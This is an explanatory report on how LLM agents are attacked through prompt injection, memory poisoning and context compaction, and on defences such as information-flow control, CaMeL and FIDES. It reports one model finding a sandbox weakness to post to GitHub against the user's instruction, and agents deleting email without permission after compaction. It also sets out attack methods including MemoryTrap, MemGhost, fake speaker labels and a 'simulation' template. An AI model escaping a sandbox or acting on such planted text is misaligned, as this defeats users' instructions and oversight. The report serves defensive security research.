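OpenAI also reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and reports that training this model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. The report gives no figures for either claim, but it is still stronger evidence of an effect of length than Yue's account, because OpenAI can compare many runs of its own models. It also suggests that developers can reduce the effect without shortening the context.

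In one of the failures, a user asked the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to improve the training of a small language model, and to post the results only to Slack. The challenge's instructions were for participants to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results publicly on GitHub. Nobody had planted the GitHub instruction as an attack, but the model still followed it instead of the user's.

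OpenAI attributes the sandbox escape to persistence. Earlier models stopped trying to post to GitHub when they hit the restriction, while this one kept trying. A long run therefore gives an agent more time to find a way around a safeguard, however many tokens are in its window. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to something the user would never approve. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

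### Planted text that affects later sessions

Clearing the context, as Bing did after five turns, does not remove text that an assistant has saved to memory. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to exploit this in ordinary web marketing. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to plant text in the assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

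These links avoid one of the protections in the instruction hierarchy because the model receives a third party's text as a message from the user, with the user's authority. The text is also very short, often a single sentence. Microsoft's findings are strong evidence that companies attempt this, but they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds, because Microsoft does not report a success rate. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours could no longer be reproduced.

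Researchers at Cisco demonstrated a more serious attack on Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) calls the method MemoryTrap. It worked as follows:

1. The user asked the agent to set up a software project that contained a malicious package.
2. The agent offered to install the packages, and the user approved.
3. The installation ran a script that overwrote the agent's memory files for every project.
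4. The script also changed the user's settings, so that the agent would load its memory even if the user had switched this feature off.

In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into its system prompt, where the model treated them as instructions from the user. After the attack, the researchers asked where to store a secret key for an outside service. The agent recommended putting it in the source code, where anyone with access to the project could read it, and gave no warning.

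Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it treats the machine's user and any script running as that user as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This argument has some merit, since an attacker who can already run code on a computer can do harm in many other ways. The memory gave the attacker's text persistence and authority, which came from where the text was placed rather than from its length.

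An attacker may be able to plant a false memory in an agent with a single email, without running any code. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called MemGhost to write such emails. They sent the emails through a real mail server, mixed with harmless ones, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no sign of having done so, and later acted on it in a new session. MemGhost succeeded in 87.5 percent of 56 test cases against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 percent against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

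The attacker could not see the agent's replies or try again. MemGhost had instead been trained on a local copy of a typical personal agent and rewarded when the copy saved the false memory without mentioning it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues assume that users see only the agent's messages and don't routinely inspect its memory. This assumption is plausible for an assistant that checks mail in the background, but a user who reads the saved notes could stop the attack before it has any effect.

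*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found it harder to get text into memory, as outside text seldom led the tested agents to overwrite their own memory files. MemGhost's specialised training may explain part of the difference. Instructions already in the memory files, however, worked in both the current session and later ones. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that MINJA, another well-known memory attack, achieved its high success rates under idealised conditions, so the rate in ordinary use remains uncertain.

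The same article describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to store each memory with its source, a risk score, and whether the user confirmed it. This would preserve some of the information an agent otherwise loses when it turns a stranger's email into its own note. Limiting memory length would help much less, because a false memory may be only one sentence long.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

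Public competitions fall between laboratory tests and field evidence, because real people write the attacks but the agents' tasks are simulated. The security company Gray Swan ran one such competition with several AI developers and government AI institutes from Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

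The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or a shopping service, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They wrote text for one fixed slot in the latest tool result, file or web page. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed this in its reply to the user. In one scenario, participants had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

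Overall, about 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8 percent for Kimi K2 and 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the whole conversation. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off the extra filters that some place around their models.

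The results provide little evidence about context length. Each scenario had a fixed history, the attacker's slot was always in the last part of that history, and the researchers did not break down attack success by token count. Attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time in tool-use scenarios, 3.1 percent in computer use and 2.5 percent in coding, but these settings differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of length. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may have resisted better in coding because those histories, which came from real agent sessions, resembled the models' safety training.

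The attackers' strategies are more informative about content. Attempts that repeated an instruction succeeded only 3.5 percent of the time, slightly above the overall average, even though repetition should increase the instruction's total share of attention. Faking the agent's own reasoning worked 4.3 percent of the time, and faking earlier messages from the user or assistant worked 3.7 percent. These gaps are small, and participants chose which models to attack with each strategy, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the results don't suggest that repetition is especially effective.

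One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only minor changes. Its success did not depend on a particular conversation history.

The choice of model mattered far more than any of these strategies. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks worked 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 percent against its successor Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 344 of the attacks had first succeeded against that model and only 44 against Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so its rate may be lower partly because no attacks were designed for it.

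According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August. It has also organised a three-week public challenge against production agents, which should be closer to real-world conditions.

### What developers report about prompt injection

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, are another possible source of evidence. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down its prompt injection results by the kind of agent, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat does not mention a breakdown by context length.

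The attacker's success rate varied greatly with the kind of agent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

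The number of attempts matters in long runs because an agent that reads more outside text may encounter more attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares these results with the success rates expected if each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success.

| Attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 | At least one succeeded | Expected if attempts were independent |
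|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The two columns are close at 10 attempts but far apart at 100, probably because some tasks or attack goals are much harder to exploit than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones keep failing. Multiplying the number of attacks in a long run by an average success rate can therefore overstate the danger, but 63 percent is still far too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

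Newer models have improved on these results. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. An overall rate can still obscure the effect of context length, because two models with the same average could differ widely once their windows hold 500,000 tokens. To reveal such a difference, developers would have to report results for the same injections at several context lengths.

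## Trials of shortening, filtering and summarising the context

If less context made an agent more resistant to manipulation, every way of shortening the context should help. Developers shorten it by dropping, selecting or summarising text. Dropping deletes text by age, usually the oldest first. Selecting keeps the passages that score highest on a measure such as relevance to the user's question. Summarising is the usual form of compaction.

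Suppose the user first tells the email assistant never to send anything without approval. The assistant then reads sixty emails about a conference in Lisbon, and the fortieth contains a planted instruction. If the application keeps only the last ten emails, both the user's rule and the planted instruction disappear. If it keeps the passages most relevant to the conference, the rule disappears because it doesn't mention Lisbon, but a planted instruction about the conference stays. A summary could contain either, both or neither. These shorter windows therefore aren't equally safe. The guardrails in *LongGuard* likewise recovered only when the shortened text still contained the unsafe passage.

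### Dropping old text

Models sometimes work better with less text. In *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), models built websites over ten rounds of user requests, in conversations that could exceed 100,000 tokens. On a subset of 12 conversations, Claude 4 Sonnet passed 42.0 percent of 426 checks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, 44.6 percent with 20,000 and 47.8 percent with 10,000. The limit applied to the context window according to the paper's text, but to the model's output according to its table, so it is unclear how much of the earlier conversation the model lost.

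The checks measured whether the websites worked. Nobody attacked the model, so the gain of about six points is evidence of capability, not resistance to manipulation. The gain was much larger when the model received all the requests in a single prompt and passed 76.1 percent of the checks.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still obey a rule after an application shortens their history. Each test began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, the application shortened the history, and the user then asked for the forbidden action. The agent broke the rule 38 percent of the time when the application kept only recent text, but never when it also kept the oldest turn.

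Dropping old text deletes any attacks in it, which helps if the agent hasn't yet acted on them or copied them into its notes. But age is a poor basis for choosing what to drop, because users tend to state their rules early and an attacker's email can arrive at any time.

### Selecting the most relevant passages

A filter that selects text by relevance should remove an instruction to write a shoe advert from a document about architecture. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, built a filter on this idea that needs no training and no examples of attacks. It splits a document into passages of about a sentence and converts each one, along with the user's question, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the set of passages S with the highest score:

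score(S) = −½ ln(1 − s²) − α × V

Here s is the similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the set, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The first term estimates mutual information, which is the information the passages and the question share. V measures how widely the passages differ from their average, and α, which the researchers set to 0.4, controls how much V counts against the set.

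For example, a set of passages with a similarity of 0.8 and a spread of 0.4 would score 0.51 − 0.16, or 0.35. Adding the advert instruction might lower the similarity to 0.75 and raise the spread to 0.6, which would cut the score to 0.17. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the filter gives every passage a weight and adjusts the weights in 20 steps to raise the score. It then keeps the passages with the highest weights, 5 in a short document and 40 in a long one.

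To test the effect of length, Phan and colleagues made a long version of the short text accompanying each of 694 questions. The long versions averaged 4,032 words. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the extra material, which was on the same topic but did not contain the answer. The table shows averages over five fixed types of attack on Llama-3.1-70B.

| Defence | Attack success, short text | Attack success, long text | Correct answers, short text | Correct answers, long text |
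|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 75.5% | 39.4% | 29.9% |
| Reminder before the text to ignore instructions in it | 43.1% | 81.4% | 55.7% | 20.4% |
| Warning about malicious content | 51.1% | 80.4% | 55.4% | 27.6% |
| RAGDefender, which removes passages by their similarity to one another | 52.3% | 81.0% | 37.4% | 23.4% |
| Question repeated after the text | 29.4% | 25.5% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% | 91.9% | 89.3% |

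Without a defence, context length had little effect on attack success. Attack success rose by five points in this model, stayed at about 87 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and fell by three points in Qwen3-30B. This agrees with the results for undefended models in *LongPIBench*.

Three of the defences became almost useless on long text in Llama-3.1-70B. In the two smaller models, these three did little even on short text, and their effect changed by no more than six points on long text. Repeating the question after the text worked slightly better on long documents than on short ones in all three models. This fits the many-shot experiments, in which an example refusal worked far better at the end of the context than at the start.

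With MINE, no fixed attack succeeded more than 3.31 percent of the time on long text in any of the three models. The choice of passages seems to matter more than their number. On short texts, attacks against Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 7.6 percent of the time when Phan and colleagues kept the five passages most similar to the question, compared with 0.6 percent when they kept the five that MINE chose.

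The method did much worse against an attacker who knew how it worked and what settings it used. This attacker surrounded the hostile instruction with text on the document's topic, so that the filter would treat the two as one passage, and planted one of these passages at each end of the document. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the attack succeeded 4.76 percent of the time on short text and 23.20 percent on long text. Correct answers fell from 85 to 65 percent. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because the filter kept eight times as many passages from the long documents, which left more room for a hostile one.

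A relevance filter selects passages by topic, without checking who wrote them or whether they are true. An email that changes the bank details for the Lisbon hotel is highly relevant to a request to pay for the hotel, so the filter would probably keep it. Phan and colleagues distinguish injection, which gives the model a new task, from poisoning, which supplies a false answer to the user's own question. Poisoned text is on topic by design, so a relevance filter offers little protection against it.

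Relevance filters can also remove rules, as Rhea's retrieval step did when it ran without the instruction memory. MINE avoids this by filtering only retrieved documents, not the user's request.

Phan and colleagues also tested MINE on 510 attacks hidden in agents' tool results. MINE cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 96.5 to 2.1 percent with Llama-3.1-70B and from 98.8 to 0.1 percent with Qwen3-30B. But they checked only whether the agent's output had the right format, not whether the agent finished the user's task, so MINE's effect on task completion is unknown.

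### Rules that disappear from summaries

Summarising can remove a rule without anyone choosing to delete it. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a procedure for summarising a coding agent's message history. If the history is too long to summarise, the application first deletes the oldest groups of messages. It keeps the system messages word for word, but a rule the user gave halfway through survives only if the model includes it in the summary.

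Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the conditions of the OpenClaw incident, in which an agent began deleting a user's email after compaction. They told an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. At 100,000 tokens, the application compacted the history, and the user then sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

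The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule by making deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions without it (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8 percent). These results make Summer Yue's explanation of the original incident more plausible, though they can't confirm what happened in that run.

In a larger test with 15 rules, summarising and other compaction methods kept an average of 17 percent of the rules. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost none. On one set of agent transcripts, retention reached about 90 percent when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but at 100,000 tokens one of the better summarisers kept only 36 percent. The summaries stayed about the same length while covering ten times as much material, which left less room for each rule.

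Summaries can lose rules even when the summariser is told to keep them. According to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the summarisation prompt used by OpenAI's coding agent Codex already includes a request for constraints and user preferences. When Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt specifically for retaining such rules, retention improved but stayed below 40 percent in long chats. Summaries usually omit rules rather than distort them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), summaries of coding sessions contradicted only 3 of 269 constraints.

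Chen found similar losses in seven models. None broke a rule while it was visible in the full history, but after compaction they broke rules 30 percent of the time. In the five models Chen examined more closely, the violation rate was zero when the rule survived compaction and 38 percent when it didn't. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced resistance, raising the violation rate from 7 to 28 percent.

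A further test separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of text length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60 percent of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Length can't explain why the shorter text produced more violations, but a history of 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out an effect of length in much larger windows.

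Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, by only 6 points, and models often follow these norms without a specific instruction. A rule in the system message was safe because the application didn't summarise that message.

Both studies fixed most of the problem by storing rules separately and adding them back after compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list any rules it found. This preserved more than 90 percent of the rules and raised compliance from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. The test offered two choices, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

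Chen's version added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main experiment. Agents still completed 99 percent of the permitted actions in a separate test. But when a recent message impersonated the operator and cancelled the rules, violations rose to 17 percent. Labelling the stored rules as the operator's own lowered that rate only to 10 percent.

### Hostile text that survives summaries

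An attacker can try to influence what the summariser leaves out. Chen planted text in a document to urge the summariser to omit the company's rules, and tried several wordings. With the most effective wording for each model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules 65 percent of the time, GLM-5.1 85 percent and DeepSeek-V4 100 percent. The document's length alone accounted for many of these violations, as the rates without any instruction to the summariser were 40, 40 and 85 percent.

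An attacker's instruction can also survive summarising and gain authority from it. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) studied this in the summarising code and prompts of nine open-source coding agents. Five of them flatten the conversation into plain text before summarising it and mark each speaker with a text label. An attacker can put a fake label in a file or web page to make the words after it appear to come from the user. With these five agents, between 87 and 100 percent of summaries recorded the attacker's text as the user's instruction. The other four store the speaker separately from the text, and the attack never worked on them.

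The attack worked equally well at every length. In one of the vulnerable agents, the forged instruction appeared in the summary as the user's in all three runs at each length, up to about 908,000 tokens. In a separate test of five successive compactions, a planted claim that entered the first summary was still present in the fifth.

The agent was less likely to act on the forged instruction when the summary came from a longer history. It ran the attacker's command in five of five trials with a history of 26,000 tokens, but in two of five with 263,000. Dabirsiaghi found the same rates when the user had genuinely approved the command. The agent therefore seems to have become more cautious about the command when it was one detail in a fuller summary, rather than better at recognising the forgery. Five trials at each length are too few to estimate the size of this effect.

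Compaction can also weaken a defence outside the model. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) tested Progent, a program that uses the user's request to determine which actions the agent may take. Claude Code and Codex insert their summaries as user messages, so Progent can treat a summary as the user's request. In a reproduction of this arrangement, attacks that Progent had previously blocked succeeded in 31 of 100 cases after compaction, almost as many as the 33 without Progent.

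Of 1,472 summaries, 918 omitted the attacker's identifier, such as an account number, and none of the permissions based on those 918 named it. But of the 410 banking summaries that omitted the identifier, 78 still led Progent to allow the attacker's transfer, because the permission didn't specify a recipient. Adding harmless tool calls to lengthen the session usually didn't cause the summariser to drop the attacker's details.

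Summaries that keep the details an agent needs may be especially likely to keep an attacker's data too. When Fei and colleagues asked for summaries to include exact recipients and account numbers, which a banking agent needs, 80 percent of the summaries kept the attacker's identifier. The figure was 15 percent in travel tasks, where few attacks involved an identifier.

Stronger summarisers often flagged planted instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user named the account for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different one. When Progent was given the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 59 or 91 percent of cases, depending on which model wrote the permissions. It never allowed that payment when it was given only the user's own words.

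The proposed remedy gives Progent an exact, authenticated copy of the user's messages while the agent reads the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 trials. The protection comes from separating the two inputs and doesn't depend on how short either one is.

### Compression that weakens refusals

Some systems compress text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words. Developers train the compressor to preserve the text's meaning, but a model may need more than that to recognise a request it should refuse. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) compressed entire user requests and compared the refusal rates with those for ordinary text. They used the compressors ICAE, which produces a fixed number of vectors, and ARC, which produces a variable number. The table shows the results for the harmful requests they held back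 for testing.

| Model and compressor | Refused as ordinary text | Refused after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Refusal rates also fell for every model on HarmBench and on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on HarmBench dropped from 84.0 to 47.5 percent.

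To find out why, Nguyen and Lin trained a simple classifier to identify the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. In the two models with ICAE, this pattern was strong when the models refused a harmful request in ordinary text, but collapsed when they read the compressed version. The compressed request apparently kept enough meaning for the models to answer it, but not the features that normally trigger a refusal.

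The researchers restored many refusals by editing the vectors. They measured how adding a note that a request broke safety guidelines changed the vectors, then applied that change to vectors that a classifier judged harmful. At the strongest setting, Mistral-7B v0.2 refused 57.5 percent of the HarmBench requests, up from 16.5 percent and the same as without compression. It still refused almost no safe requests.

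The experiment is a clear case of a model resisting less when it read a more compact input, but it doesn't show that ordinary written summaries weaken refusals. Most systems with this kind of compression apply it only to long documents and leave the user's request as text. The models are small, and the researchers counted refusals rather than harmful answers.

### The cost of filtering an agent's text

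A filter can lower an agent's attack success rate by removing text the agent needs. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports results for the detector PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time without a defence and never with PIGuard. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. When attackers adapted their text to the agent and PIGuard, they succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without a defence.

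*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar drop in completed tasks when GPT-4o's context was filtered on AgentDojo. Under attack, the agent completed 60.9 percent of the users' tasks without a defence, 32.0 percent with an injection detector and 69.9 percent when the application repeated the user's request. Repeating the request made the context longer and helped the agent complete more tasks. Part of the drop with the detector is due to the benchmark, because some of its attacks overwrite information the task requires, which no filter could recover.

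Shortening the context still has benefits, since a shorter window costs less to process, may improve a model's work and can remove attacks the agent hasn't acted on. These benefits are easiest to get by removing text the agent clearly no longer needs, such as the full text of an email it has already answered. The risk is greatest when the application shortens the user's rules along with everything else, or loses track of who wrote what. Developers can avoid much of this risk by storing the user's exact words and the source of each passage before they trim anything.

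## The security argument for keeping untrusted text out of the context

Two principles from computer security support keeping untrusted text out of an agent's context, even if a long context has no effect on the model. Least privilege gives each part of a system only the powers its job requires. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and limits where it can go. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces information-flow control to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning and describes how recent defences apply it to agents.

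### From one hostile email to limits on the agent

For an agent, the argument has four steps:

1. A model reads instructions and data in the same sequence, so any text in its context may influence what it writes next.
2. If a stranger wrote some of that text, the stranger may have influenced everything the model writes afterwards, including its tool calls.
3. Neither the developer nor the user can reliably tell from a tool call whether this has happened.
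4. After reading the text, the agent should therefore have only the powers that its developer would be willing to give the stranger.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that could do harm.

The rule against untrusted text depends on where the text comes from, not how much of it there is. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label every piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything a model derives from both kinds counts as untrusted, and so does a context window that contains any untrusted text. One short email from a stranger therefore makes the whole window untrusted, and adding 500 more emails or a hundred thousand tokens of the developer's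 own documentation doesn't change the label.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved a version of the rule and checked the proof by computer. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the application permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. An injection then cannot make the agent leak anything it would not leak if its model ignored injections. The theorem assumes that the agent fixed its plan before reading anything untrusted and that each injection triggers a single tool call. It covers leaks of private data, but not harmful actions that reveal nothing.

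Dongol found that removing an agent's sending tool reliably stops an injection from sending out private data only if the tool is removed before the agent first reads untrusted text. If the agent reads a stranger's email and then a private file while it still has the tool, an injection in the email can send the file before the tool is removed. Removing the tool between the email and the file is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

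This protection can make an agent less useful, since an agent that loses its sending tool can't answer the email it has just read. A system that blocks every tool call would also satisfy the theorem, so developers have to measure separately whether the agent can still do its work.

### How the risk grows with the number of documents

The window's label changes once, at the first untrusted document, but the risk of a hijack keeps rising with every further one, even if length has no effect on the model. Suppose each document is hostile with probability p, and the agent follows a hostile document with probability q. One document then does harm with probability pq, and the chance that at least one of m documents does harm is

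1 − (1 − pq)^m.

The table uses p = 0.001, or one hostile document in a thousand, and compares two values of q.

| Untrusted documents read | Risk if the agent follows 20% of attacks | Risk if it follows 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

A model that is one-tenth as likely to be manipulated by each document can read about ten times as many documents at the same overall risk. A developer who gives a more resistant model more to read can therefore lose the whole improvement in security.

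The formula assumes the documents are independent, but they often aren't. One attacker may send a batch of hostile emails, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If hostile documents always came in batches of ten, at the same average rate, the risk over 500 documents would be about 4.4 percent instead of 9.5 percent. Dependence can't raise the risk much above 9.5 percent, because the risk never exceeds m × p × q, which is 10 percent here. But p is an average over many users, and someone an attacker has singled out may receive a hostile email every day.

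Only untrusted documents count towards m, so deleting the developer's documentation from the window leaves m unchanged. Deleting an email after the agent has acted on it is too late to prevent the attack. A developer can lower the risk by having the agent open fewer untrusted documents, or by limiting the damage a successful attack can do.

### One email task under four designs

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find this week's messages about the Lisbon conference, summarise them and send the summary to a colleague, Maria. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passport scan to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this message can also send email and open files.

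The context-minimisation pattern, one of six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, removes text that the next step doesn't need. For example, the model first turns a user's request into a fixed query with a search term, a date range and a recipient. The application then deletes the request, and the model writes a summary from the search results. If the user had unknowingly pasted a malicious passage into the request, that passage could no longer affect the summary.

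The planted instruction still reaches the model, however, because the model reads the emails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the pattern for customer-service and medical chatbots, where the danger is in the user's prompt, but not for email assistants. They describe its drawbacks but do not measure them. In the Lisbon task, a request to keep the summary to three sentences would be lost when the prompt is removed, unless the query had a field for it.

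The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, protects against the emails themselves. It gives the tools to a privileged model that never reads untrusted text, and gives the untrusted text to a quarantined model that has no tools:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and calls the search tool.
2. The application stores the emails in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name.
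3. The quarantined model reads the emails and writes a summary, which the application stores in another variable.
4. The privileged model calls the sending tool with Maria's address and the name of the summary variable.
5. Ordinary software replaces the name with the text and sends the message.

The hidden instruction can't forward the passport scan, because the quarantined model that reads it can't open or send anything. But it can still corrupt the summary. The model might leave out a deadline, add a false one, or include a new injection aimed at Maria's own assistant. If the application has also given the model private data, the model could hide some of it in the summary.

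CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. Its privileged model writes a complete program for the task before the agent opens any email. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and tags every value (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and a security policy checks them before each tool call. In the Lisbon task, the program would contain one search, one summary and one message to Maria. If the program had to get Maria's address from an email, the address's tag would mark it as coming from an untrusted source, and the policy could block the message.

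CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program. The text can still affect which existing branch runs and, unless a policy prevents it, change the data passed along. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also shows gaps in the tracking. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program makes the change, but not if it skips it, so an unchanged variable can reveal that the balance is high.

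*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports how CaMeL affects task completion when its policies are switched off, which leaves mainly the separation between the two models. On 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shared among four others, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle results it will never see.

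CaMeL completes fewer tasks when its policies are enforced. Garby and colleagues ran 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7 percent of the runs without policies and 37.5 percent with them. With MiMo-v2.5, completion fell from 70.8 to 37.5 percent. These estimates are rough, with margins of error above 20 points, but the drop was large with both models.

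The security gain from the policies looks small by comparison. In the completed runs across the two models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them. However, about two thirds of the benchmark's attacks need a tool that the program for the user's task would never call, so separation alone should stop them. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would choose attacks that need only the tools the program already calls.

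Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, applies information-flow control without requiring the whole plan in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time and reads trusted data directly. The application hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the context untrusted. In the Lisbon task, the planner can pass the hidden emails to a quarantined model and send the resulting summary to Maria. It can also open the emails itself, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later consequential action.

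The planner can sometimes use a little information from untrusted text without having the text in its context. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event when an email contains a meeting request, the quarantined model's output is limited to yes or no. A policy may allow the planner to act on that answer because one bit is too small to carry an instruction, though the answer could still be wrong. FIDES also doesn't prevent an attacker from inferring private information from the order in which the agent calls its tools.

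In the researchers' tests of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded with no defence and none succeeded with policies on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| AgentDojo environment | No defence | Labels and policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
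| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column gives results for an application that follows the rule but lets the planner read everything. The first untrusted result makes the context untrusted, and most later actions fail the check. Hiding that text recovers much of the loss everywhere except travel, where the policies allow many tools to run in an untrusted context anyway. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, narrowed the gap, and FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks with it.

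### Successors from 2026

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to isolation, because benchmarks let the undefended agent act freely while many real agents ask the user to approve every consequential action. When the researchers counted only AgentDojo tasks completed without any approval, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3 percent, FIDES 50.1 percent and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1 percent. This result supports isolation only for users who would otherwise insist on approving every consequential action. For users who already let an agent act alone, isolation still reduces the number of tasks it completes.

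PRUDENTIA gives the planner the policies so that it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which makes the document trusted. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. In tests on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, injections diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases and never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also completed at least as many tasks. But the user's only goals in these tests were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither depends on what strangers have written.

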